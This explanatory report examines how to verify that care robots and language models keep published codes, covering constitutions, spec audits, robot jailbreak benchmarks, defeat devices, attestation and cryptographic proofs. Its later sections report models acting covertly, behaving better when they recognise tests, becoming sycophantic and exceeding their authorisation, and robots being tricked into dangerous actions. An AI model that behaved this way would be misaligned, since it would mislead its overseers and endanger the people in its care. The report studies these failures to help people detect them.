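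Dennis and Fisher therefore expect people to test purely learned systems, and point out that testers also need to know which properties they want. Researchers in machine ethics have little experience with such testing. According to Dyoub and Lisi, most work on building ethical machines includes no evaluation or only an informal one. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no agreed way to validate such machines. Many researchers gave their machine a well-known dilemma and counted a particular resolution as a success. A few dilemmas are a poor sample of a care robot's work, which consists mostly of ordinary decisions about tablets, cameras and telephone calls.

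### Comparing machines with people

One way to judge a machine without looking inside it is to compare it with people. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a *moral Turing test*, in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell it from the person.

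A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, because the judge would notice the difference. In the comparative version, the judge instead decides which of the two is less moral, so better answers don't count against the machine. Language models can do well on that version. In one experiment, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and they rated GPT-4's above people's on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. But good answers are weak evidence of good conduct, because a care robot with such a model might explain well why nobody should film a resident without her consent and still leave its camera on.

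Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that imitation is the wrong standard. A machine could pass a test of imitation by deceiving the judge, or by giving acceptable answers for inadequate reasons. A machine that matched people could also behave worse than it is able to. They proposed verification instead, and wanted designers to build machines whose reasoning is transparent, accountable and a reliable guide to what they will do.

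Their criticism is convincing, but their remedy is hard to apply to a network whose reasoning nobody can follow. The test is also still disputed. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further defence in 2025. Someone checking a promised code can largely ignore this dispute, because the company promised to turn the camera off on request, not to make its robot resemble a nurse.

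### Five ethicists and GenEth

The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test uses ethicists as judges. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) applies the test to a program that learns an ethical principle from cases. For each case, an ethicist compares two actions, scores how far each satisfies or violates certain duties, and indicates which is better.

One set of cases concerns whether an automated car should take control from its driver. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of her lane, with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and -1 for respecting her autonomy, and leaving her in control scores -1 and +1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so GenEth records a difference of +2 for the lane and -2 for autonomy. It starts with a principle under which every action is at least as good as every other, then raises the differences the principle requires until its results match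 the ethicist's judgment in every case.

GenEth learned a five-clause principle from six driving cases. Under the first three clauses, one action is preferable to another if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing harm to people. The other two combine several duties, including respecting the driver's autonomy and keeping to the speed limit.

People can read this principle, so they can look for faults in it. Suppose the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. The first clause makes taking control preferable, because the car would steer back into its lane, but the third clause makes leaving her in control preferable, because that better prevents harm. In GenEth's scheme, two actions that are each preferable to the other are equally good, so the principle as printed gives the car no reason to avoid the child instead of staying in its lane. None of the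 six cases involves a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety. Anderson and Anderson expect more cases to refine the principle, and one case of this kind might be enough to correct it.

The Ethical Turing Test didn't reveal the fault. It compared the program's answers with those of five ethicists in four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. The article reports 28 questions in each domain, but 140 answers from five people make 28 questions in total.

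The 88% is less impressive than it looks. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Of the 28 questions, 17 were cases that GenEth had learned from. GenEth builds its principle to fit those cases, so they test only whether outsiders share the judgements the project gave it. Only the four independent ethicists' 44 answers to the other 11 questions can show whether the principle works beyond its training.

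Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to bring out their ethical features would improve the result. This might clear up misunderstandings, but it would raise the score without changing the program. The test also skips the hardest part of the job for a robot in someone's home, which is working out from a camera and a microphone how much harm a refusal might do. In each training case, people had already scored the duties.

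### Codes in ordinary language

Roboticists who were asked about Asimov's laws in 2009 objected that nobody knew how to program a robot with rules written in English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this objection and reply that such rules can now be used to steer a robot. They work at Google DeepMind, where researchers control robots with vision-language models, learned systems that take in both images and text.

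A *robot constitution* here is a list of rules for safe behaviour, written in ordinary language, which the model receives as an introduction to its task. In one example, the model Gemini 1.5 Pro received a constitution, a picture of a kitchen and an instruction for a robot chef to leave the room with the stove on. It answered that this would break the constitution, cited the rule on fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

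A family could read such a constitution and even help to write it. Plain language makes the rules easier to inspect, but proving that the robot obeys them is no easier, because the component that applies them is a learned system. A program that evaluates a SLEEC rule treats the word "unless" the same way every time, while a model might apply the same English sentence correctly in one kitchen and incorrectly in the next.

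Sermanet and colleagues generate most of their rules automatically, from pictures of dangerous situations and hospital reports of injuries. They also compare short constitutions with long, detailed ones, which held up better when the model was adversarial or compromised. A rule such as "do what's best for humanity" relies on the model already being well-intentioned. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend a single constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ.

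Companies that make chatbots publish similar codes. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles. In the training method behind it, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, and the results become training data. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document, which explains the company's reasons and mostly favours good judgement over fixed rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revises often, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. The Spec also gives detailed guidance with examples.

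Explaining the reasons for a rule may well help a model handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it makes breaches harder to establish. Testers know what to look for when a code forbids helping anyone build a biological weapon, but when it requires good judgement, two reasonable testers may disagree about whether an answer breaks it.

### Measuring whether a model follows its code

A code of 50 sentences may apply to millions of situations. Testers need thousands of examples, more than people can easily write and mark by hand, so they use other models for much of the work. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, describe their study as the first systematic audit of language models against their makers' own published codes. The procedure has four steps:

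1. A test-making model turns each statement in the code into scenarios. For a statement about being "rationally optimistic", one scenario is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
2. The model writes prompts for each scenario. A judging model rates the answers to them from 1 to 5, and the ratings guide the search for more prompts.
3. The researchers keep 20 prompts for each statement, with a spread of ratings, and check a small random sample by hand.
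4. The model under test answers the prompts. A judging model receives the statement, with examples of good and bad answers, and decides whether each answer complies.

The audit covered 16 models from six developers and used 2,360 prompts for 118 statements. Its main measure is whether a company's models follow the company's code as judged by the company's own model, which is a modest standard. On this measure, Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%.

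The researchers chose the prompts to produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models break their codes in ordinary use. While generating the prompts, the researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make the tests, answer them and judge the answers. The final set may therefore be unusually hard for GPT-4.1, which would put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

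Google's score is also questionable because the audit tested Gemini models against 23 rules from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. Google probably never promised that Gemini would follow them. Similarly, Claude and Gemini models did badly on OpenAI's rule that a refusal should usually be a single sentence with no preaching, but this breaks no promise by Anthropic or Google.

A company's model might also rate that company's products too highly. Ahmed and colleagues checked this by averaging the verdicts of three judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the scores changed little. This is some evidence against favouritism, but all three judges could still make the same mistake.

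When a model fails a test, it can be hard to say whose mistake it is. Under one statement in the Model Spec, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the statement's narrow wording over its spirit, but they also blame the wording itself. Arguably, the judges verified the answers correctly against a statement that needed better validation, since most people would want the CPR instructions.

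The audit is also out of date as a report on particular products. It used Anthropic's 2023 constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, and both companies have since published new versions and released new models. The method still applies, though a document that relies on judgement will be harder to divide into separate statements.

Testers hardly need a judging model to check the care robot's promises. A stopwatch shows whether the robot called within a minute, and a count of tablets shows whether it gave too many. Another advantage of narrow promises is that testers can spend their effort finding difficult situations instead of arguing about the results.

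### Dangerous scenes without the danger

Testers can't put a real child next to a malfunctioning robot, so for their ASIMOV benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues edited frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model proposed a change to each scene, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made it. For each picture, the model then wrote instructions for the robot and several contexts. For example, using the chainsaw to cut a leg off the table might be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

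Other questions come from hospital injury reports. In one, a man is slicing carrots for a salad, and the model has to classify forgetting the slicer's guard as undesirable or not. The benchmark's evaluation set contains 2,273 actions or instructions, and people supplied 1,140 labels for them.

The best result with a generated constitution matched the human labels in 84.3% of cases, better than with human-written constitutions or no constitution. Automatic amendments raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Even the best combination disagreed with people on nearly one question in six, though some of these disagreements may be reasonable, since people also differ about what is desirable.

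The model may answer wrongly because the constitution lacks a suitable rule or because the model applied a good rule badly. The company would need to rewrite the constitution in the first case and retrain or replace the model in the second, but the overall score doesn't distinguish between them. The benchmark asks questions about actions, so a robot that answers correctly could still act wrongly.

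Google has since added other benchmarks. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a system detects that a command will lead to harm, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. ASIMOV-Jailbreak contains prompts that try to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that there are 1,500 prompts and that the system was safe in 98.8% of attempts with Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, and in 73.5% with the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. At those rates, about 18 of the prompts would succeed against the new model and about 400 against the older one.

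For the same two models, kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives 99.5% and 82%. The two pairs of figures may come from different parts of the benchmark or different ways of scoring it. Both show a large improvement, but both come from Google. It is also unclear how far they apply to the robots, because kv.by describes Argon as a model that helped train the robot's software and run simulations for it.

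Outside testers have found higher failure rates with physical robots. Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, put a baby doll beside a baguette and told a robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, robots exceeded the accepted risk limit in 27% of Robocurve's tests. When the testers blurred the camera images, the rate rose to 88%.

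Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab the doll but put a can on a lit stove and a utensil in a toaster. Refusing one shocking instruction is therefore little evidence that a model will refuse more ordinary dangerous ones, which are much more likely to come up in a kitchen.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the care robot does much better and completes 3,000 trials without breaking its code. Let *p* be the probability that it breaks the code in any one decision. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

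(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The trials are therefore good evidence that the robot breaks its code less than about once in 1,000 decisions. But at a rate just below that, a robot that makes 10,000 decisions a day would still break its code about ten times a day.

A convenient approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. For a robot that makes 10,000 decisions a day, this gives:

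| Trials without a breach | 95% upper bound | Breaches this still permits |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 a year |

At one a minute, day and night, the trials in the last row would take about 21 years. Even then, a company with 10,000 robots could have 27 breaches a day across all its customers.

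The 95% means that a robot with a breach rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without a breach about once in 20 attempts. It is not the probability that the robot's breach rate is below 1 in 1,000. If 20 companies submitted robots with that breach rate, on average one would get through the trials without a breach by luck. The bound also doesn't measure how serious a breach would be, so a company should test the dispenser much more heavily than the robot's manners.

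The assumption that trials are independent is hard to meet. Suppose testers produce 3,000 trials by rewording 30 situations, and the robot either passes every wording of a situation or fails every one. They have then run only 30 informative trials, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10. Models that write tests can easily produce thousands of prompts that are variations on a few ideas.

The trials also have to resemble the robot's actual work. Robocurve's testers raised the failure rate from 27% to 88% by blurring the pictures. If they had tested only clear ones, no statistical analysis of the results could have revealed the effect of a greasy lens. For the care robot, a fair sample of falls would include dark bedrooms, residents under blankets and people partly hidden behind a sofa, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Nobody knows those proportions exactly, so it makes sense to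 report results for each condition separately.

The results also apply only to the version the company tested. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted feedback signals in training. Good test results for the previous version would not have ruled this out. If the care robot's company retrains its fall detector, it needs to run new trials. It shouldn't rely on the trials it used to find and correct the last faults, because the new detector may have learned those particular cases.

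No number of trials can establish that a learned system will *always* do something. The company could instead promise a rate, such as detecting at least 99% of falls under stated conditions. A test of 300 independent falls without a miss would support that promise. If the company staged 500 falls and the robot missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.6%. Among 10,000 residents who each fell twice a year, that would still allow up to about 120 missed falls a year. A family could use the promised rate to decide whether to add a pressure mat or an alarm button. The company could reserve "never" for actions that a governor or a normative supervisor can block.

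### Systems that recognise a test

These calculations assume that the robot behaves in tests as it does at home. A programmer can write a program that cheats, but a learned system may also behave differently in tests without anybody intending it. Training can make behaviour depend on anything that regularly accompanies reward. If all the staged falls take place on a padded floor, for example, a detector trained on them could come to rely on the padding. An inspector wouldn't find an instruction that recognises the test, because the dependence would be spread across the network's weights.

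Language models can do this more elaborately because they can produce text about their situation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They trained models to reason about written rules against such actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

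The researchers couldn't rule out that part of this apparent success for a plain-language code came from models recognising the tests. The reasoning that the models wrote before acting often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers also found evidence that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, and that they became more common without it. The true rate in ordinary use could therefore be well above 0.4%, and running more of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of the rate under test conditions.

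In this case, the researchers had written reasoning to examine. A fall detector produces no such text, and a language model's written reasoning may omit something that affects its behaviour. A better approach is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The company could replay recordings from real homes, or arrange unannounced trials with residents who have agreed to them. It could also compare test results with the robot's performance after it is sold. If the robot detects 99% of staged falls but families report that it missed a fifth of the real ones, something is wrong with the tests, whatever the cause. Such recordings and reports reduce residents' privacy somewhat, which is a problem for a company that advertises a camera that turns off.

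A system that recognises a test would normally behave better, so a failure is more informative than a pass. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Even if it recognised the tests, this evidently did not hide the problem.

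The case shows that tests can stop a release even when a company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But OpenAI ran these tests itself and decided what to do about the results. Outsiders heard about the failure because the release was cancelled, and they cannot know how many models failed similar tests and went on sale anyway.

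## Whether the installed program is the one promised

Suppose that an independent inspector has checked the proof for the care robot's dispenser, staged thousands of falls and found nothing wrong. All her evidence is about the program she examined. The robot in the resident's home may behave differently for three reasons:

- The company deceived her. It may install another program in the robots it sells, or it may have given her one that behaves well only during inspections.
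- The company has since replaced the program with an update.
- Someone else has altered it, such as a hacker, a repair technician or the son who wants to watch his mother.

### One changed line

The alteration can be tiny, as Vanderelst and Winfield showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). This is the paper with the shell game, in which one robot plays and only its assistant knows which of two buttons on the floor is correct. The assistant runs a version of their ethical layer with five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. They ran three experiments:

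| Assistant | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Goes to the correct button and blocks the player | Goes to the correct button and ignores the player |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The three versions differ in one line of the code that rates how desirable each predicted outcome is. A player might not recognize the aggressive version at first. Like the helpful one, it sometimes stands still and sometimes points to the other button, so she could tell them apart only by finding out which button was correct.

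Vanderelst and Winfield describe three risks. An unscrupulous manufacturer might add subtle unethical behaviour to exploit vulnerable customers. If the robot has adjustable ethical settings, a user or support engineer might choose harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose. The third risk is hacking, in their view the most serious, because one attack could turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Hackers can attack ordinary cars too, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicitly ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable because a few rules direct everything the robots do.

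The 2016 version of Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* advocates ethical robots, but argues that only governance backed by legislation can prevent their misuse. In 2018 they concluded instead that, even with strong governance, the risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

The experiments seem to support a narrower conclusion, that the assistant was dangerous because it could predict what the player would do. Many robots need that ability anyway. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, so leaving out the explicit ethics would not keep that ability from a hacker.

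The danger also depends on how much power the component has. The ethical layer can impose actions, so a corrupted version can impose harmful ones. A governor that can only block the dispenser's commands can do less damage. At worst, it blocks a tablet the resident needs or lets through one the scheduler wrongly ordered. Winfield evidently didn't think research should stop, since he co-authored the 2019 paper by Bremner and colleagues on a formally verified governor.

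Vanderelst and Winfield consider two technical defences, encrypting the rules and making the robot authenticate them with a secure server, but expect determined hackers to steal the keys. If authentication fails, the robot shuts down in the 2016 version of their paper but carries on without its explicit ethics in the 2018 version. The later choice looks unwise for a robot that depends on its governor, because a hacker could remove the rules just by making the check fail. Shutting down the whole care robot would be bad too, since it could no longer call for help if someone fell. Locking the dispenser and keeping the telephone working would be better.

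### Volkswagen's two modes

Vanderelst and Winfield believe no technical step would reduce the risk from a dishonest manufacturer, and cite Volkswagen as an example. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests.

The official emissions test was easy to recognise because the car stood on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and followed a published pattern of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected this pattern, it ran the car in a mode that met the limits for nitrogen oxides. Otherwise it used a mode with much weaker emission controls. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that cars with 2-litre engines then emitted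 up to 40 times the permitted amount, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times.

Volkswagen's engineers began to design the engine in 2006. They cheated when they realised they couldn't both meet the new limits and attract enough buyers. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some of the cars polluted far more on the road than in the test. For the next 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical faults. The company agreed to plead guilty in January 2017.

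The same program ran in the laboratory and on the road, so an inspector comparing the copy in a test car with the copy in a customer's car would have found no difference. She could have exposed the trick only by finding it in the program's text or by testing the car in conditions that the program didn't recognise. The EPA announced in September 2015 that it would screen for such "defeat devices", and a later settlement required Volkswagen to measure emissions from cars in use with portable equipment.

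### Clean and doped programs

*Software doping* means hidden functions that a manufacturer adds to a program against the interests of its users or of society. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, give examples besides diesel cars, such as printers that reject a competitor's compatible cartridges and phones that run faster when they detect a benchmark test.

The manufacturer's intention is hard to establish. D'Argenio and colleagues describe an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs. This looked deliberate but turned out to be a mistake, which Apple later corrected. Their formal definitions therefore use only the program's behaviour.

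Under the simplest definition, a program is *clean* if it responds to each standard input the same way with all permitted equipment. For example, a clean printer prints an ordinary document identically with every compatible cartridge. But Volkswagen's program would pass, because the standard inputs are those of the official test, and it behaved well on all of them. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) calls this kind of cheating "doping by switching".

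To catch it, D'Argenio and colleagues also consider inputs close to the standard ones. They assume a contract that specifies:

- a set of standard inputs, such as the official test;
- a way to measure the distance *d*_in between two inputs and the distance *d*_out between two outputs;
- a limit κ_in on how far an input may be from a standard one and still count;
- a limit κ_out on how far the outputs may then differ.

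For a program *S* that gives one output for each input, *S* is *robustly clean* if, for every standard input *i* and every input *i*′:

*d*_in(*i*, *i*′) ≤ κ_in implies *d*_out(*S*(*i*), *S*(*i*′)) ≤ κ_out

They illustrate this with two toy programs for an engine, one honest and one doped. The official test covers throttle positions up to 1. At position 1, both engines emit 0.5 units of nitrogen oxides. At position 2, the honest engine emits 1 unit and the doped one emits 2. If the contract covers both positions and allows outputs to differ by at most 1, the honest engine's increase of 0.5 complies, but the doped engine's increase of 1.5 does not.

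### Driving almost the official test

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this on a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia. They put the car on a dynamometer and drove the official European test, which lasts about 20 minutes, and then two variations. In one, they accelerated harder at four points. In the other, they added a gentle wave to the official speed, so that the target differed from it by at most 5 km/h.

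The contract covered any drive within 15 km/h of the official one and allowed emissions to differ by up to 180 milligrams per kilometre. Both variations on the official drive stayed within the 15 km/h limit, even with a human driver's imprecision.

| Drive | Carbon dioxide (g/km) | Nitrogen oxides (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Official test | 189 | 180 |
| Harder acceleration | 186 | 204 |
| Wavy speed | 182 | 584 |

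The contract generously allowed nitrogen oxide emissions to double. The harder acceleration added only 24 milligrams, but the fluctuating speed added 404 and violated the contract.

This shows that a small change in driving had a large effect on emissions, but it doesn't show why. The researchers chose the contract themselves, and constant small changes of speed might also be hard on an honestly designed engine. Even so, they argue that breaking a very generous contract is convincing evidence, even if the manufacturer never agreed to it.

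A program can be doped by the researchers' definition without meeting a court's test. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on claims about diesel cars from several manufacturers. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) reports that the claimants wanted a test based on behaviour, under which emissions should barely differ in and out of the official test. The judge instead required them to prove an intentional or impermissible purpose. She found no prohibited device in the sampled Ford, Renault and Nissan cars, but did find some in Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. Appeals are likely. The test for a promised code is closer to the researchers' definition, because a camera that turns off for inspectors and stays on for residents breaks the promise whatever the purpose.

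As with any testing, a pass doesn't prove that a program is clean, and if the program's behaviour varies, each test shows only one run. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents an automated search that steers testers towards inputs likely to break the contract.

When choosing the contract for a care robot, the inspector should vary things that the promise doesn't mention, such as the date, the room, the voice that asks and whether the robot is connected to the laboratory's network. Varying the time since the last dose could fail a robot that works as promised. A dispenser that correctly waits six hours between painkillers refuses one after five hours and 59 minutes and releases one after six hours and one minute, so it would fail a contract that requires identical outputs for inputs up to five minutes apart. If the camera turns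 off on the laboratory's network and stays on when the inspector disconnects the robot, the company must explain the difference.

### Fingerprints of the approved program

Comparing inputs can reveal a trick in the approved program. It takes a different method to detect that the robot runs another program altogether. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from a file. One common procedure, SHA-256, gives 32 bytes whatever the size of the file. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The inspector could use it as follows:

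1. The company gives her the exact file that it will install, including the weights of any neural networks.
2. She checks the proof, runs her tests and computes the file's hash.
3. She publishes the hash with a digital signature, which lets anyone confirm that it came from her.
4. Someone computes the hash of the program in the resident's robot and compares the two.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar arrangement, in which an authority signs a statement that it has verified the proof for a program with a particular hash.

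If the hashes match, the robot contains the file the inspector examined. The comparison would expose the changed line in the shell game, but it would not have exposed Volkswagen's trick if that was already in the approved file. The result also depends on who computes the hash in step 4, because a robot running a program written to deceive could report the approved hash.

*Hardware attestation* addresses this with a security chip that the main program cannot control. Many laptops already contain one. In the care robot, it could work like this:

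1. When the robot starts, a small program that nobody can rewrite computes the hash of the next piece of software, records it in the chip and then runs that software. Each piece does the same for the one after it.
2. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the random number together with the recorded hashes, using a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The inspector's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

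The random number stops an altered robot from replaying an answer it recorded before the alteration. If everything matches, the inspector has good evidence that the robot loaded the approved program when it started.

She still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and she needs to know that the chip is inside this robot and not in another one that runs the promised program and is forwarding its answers. A hacker might also take control of the program after it has loaded, without changing the file. The hashes can't detect physical changes, such as tape over a sensor, but they have to cover all the software and settings that affect behaviour. If they leave out the settings file, somebody could change the minimum time between doses from six hours to one and the robot would still pass.

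### Sealing a program without publishing it

A company may not want outsiders to read its program. Kroll and colleagues wrote mainly about decisions by governments and businesses, such as tax audits and loans, where there can be good reasons for secrecy. They point out that publishing a program isn't enough, because people can still wonder whether it was used in their own case.

One of their tools is the *cryptographic commitment*, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The company computes a commitment and an opening key from a file, then publishes the commitment and keeps the key. The commitment reveals nothing about the file, and the company can't later open it as a different file. A plain hash would hide less, because anyone who guessed the file's contents could compute the hash and confirm the guess.

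Suppose the company publishes a commitment to the care robot's program on launch day. A year later, a resident receives a double dose. A court orders the company to hand over the program and the opening key, and experts confirm that they match the commitment. The company therefore can't replace the faulty program with a corrected one and claim that the corrected one was there all along.

The commitment doesn't prove that the robot ran that program on the night in question. The company may also have sealed a meaningless file, or may claim to have lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then punish the company and assume that the missing file would have hurt its case, but they would rather prevent the problem.

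For this they propose *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing why. The company makes three commitments:

- A, to the dispenser's program;
- B, to the inputs on a particular night, such as the prescription and the time of the last dose;
- C, to the program's decision.

The company then publishes a proof that program A, given inputs B, produces decision C. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the program or the resident's prescription. If the company uses the same commitment A for every robot, the proofs also show that all residents' decisions came from the same program. The company can also prove some facts about the program, for example that it ignores a particular input.

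The proof doesn't establish that the inputs were accurate, so it would not reveal a jammed sensor. It also doesn't show that the dispenser's motor carried out the decision, or that the company logged every decision.

It also leaves open whether the program is any good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A fall detector that worked badly for people in wheelchairs would still produce valid proofs. In a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argued that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the program.

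### Proofs for large learned models

A proof for the dispenser's few comparisons would take little computation. Large neural networks are much harder, because the proof has to cover billions of multiplications. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, although a customer can check the proof in 2.36 seconds. If a robot used such a model once a second, proving one day's decisions in sequence would take more than a year, so the company would have to limit its proofs to the decisions that someone disputes.

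The paper proposes a much faster method. It commits to all of the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, and a customer can check the proof in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at around 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. It contains the values and weights along one path through the network, so it is closer to a spot check than a proof of the whole calculation. A company that cheated in a small part of the network might pass any single check.

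Other researchers are trying to make full proofs practical. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a provider publishes a fingerprint of its model and attaches a proof to every answer. The paper claims that the method can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and that proof size and checking time don't grow with the model. This helps the customer, but the provider still has to produce the proof. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a network separately, so that many computers can share the work. Its reported proof size of about 6.9 kilobytes per layer is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, which is narrow for a modern language model.

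Researchers have also started work on proofs of training, which could in principle support a promise not to train on recordings from residents' homes. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) estimates the computation needed for such proofs for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. The estimates add up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, rather than timings of complete proofs.

Attestation is currently the more practical choice for a robot that has to act within a second, because it adds almost no time to each decision. The drawback is that customers have to trust a chip instead of a proof.

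### Updates after approval

Volkswagen also misused updates. When parts began to fail in some of its diesel cars around 2012, engineers suspected the cars were spending too long in the cleaner test mode, which strained the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only on detecting a test. They also added a feature that used the steering wheel's angle to detect when a car was on a dynamometer. The company installed the changes in customers' cars and, according to the Department of Justice, falsely said the update improved durability and emissions.

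A published hash would have shown that the program had changed, but every legitimate update changes the hash too. The inspector has to examine the new version before she signs it, and the robot should refuse to install anything without her signature. It should also refuse older versions, even signed ones. Otherwise, a hacker could reinstall last year's program, which has a valid signature but still contains the clock fault that the company has since corrected.

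This takes time, and a delay can be dangerous when the update fixes a security hole. Banning remote updates also has drawbacks. Kroll and colleagues cite news reports that Dick Cheney, the former American vice-president, had remote updates disabled on his heart implant to keep hackers out, which meant any update would require surgery.

A sensible compromise is for the company to keep the dispenser's governor on its own chip and require a new proof and signature for every update to it. The governor is small and should rarely need to change. The company could update the speech recognition more freely, as long as that software can reach the dispenser only through the governor.

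Robots that continue to learn in the home are harder to approve. As Kroll and colleagues point out, if a system adjusts itself after every decision, any description of it is out of date as soon as it is published. The same is true of a hash. The company could stop the learning before approval and treat each later round of training as an update. If it wants the robot to learn a resident's voice or the layout of her flat, it could keep what the robot learns in a separate store, and the inspector could test whether the approved program keeps its promises whatever that store contains.

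## Who answers when a robot breaks its code

Suppose the care robot passed its inspection, runs the approved program and still gives the resident two painkillers in one night. Her family will want to know why it happened and who has to put it right. The company's promise settles neither question by itself. To make the promise enforceable, somebody has to define what the company must show, usually in a standard. A regulator then needs the power to check, and the law has to set consequences for a breach or a false claim.

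### What the standards ask for

Technical standards differ in how much they require. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) distinguishes between specifications, which set explicit requirements, test methods, which are procedures that produce a result, and guidelines, which offer general information or options. Because guidelines only offer information or options, a robot can hardly fail one in the way it can fail a specification or a test.

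The paper's example of a guideline is BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) write in *Robot Accident Investigation* that it is almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards, such as deception, addiction and loss of privacy. Designers assess the risk of each for their own robot and take steps to reduce it, and the guide suggests how to verify those steps. The current edition revises parts of the guide to help people identify ethical risks, according to *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) by BSI, the British standards body. BSI warns in *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* that the suggested measures may not be enough in every scenario.

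If the care robot's company followed the guide, it would produce a document that names the camera as a threat to privacy and the "off" command as the remedy. The document would be evidence that somebody had thought about the problem, but not that the command turns the camera off. A family that wanted to know what "designed in line with BS 8611" meant would have to pay BSI £232 for a copy of the guide.

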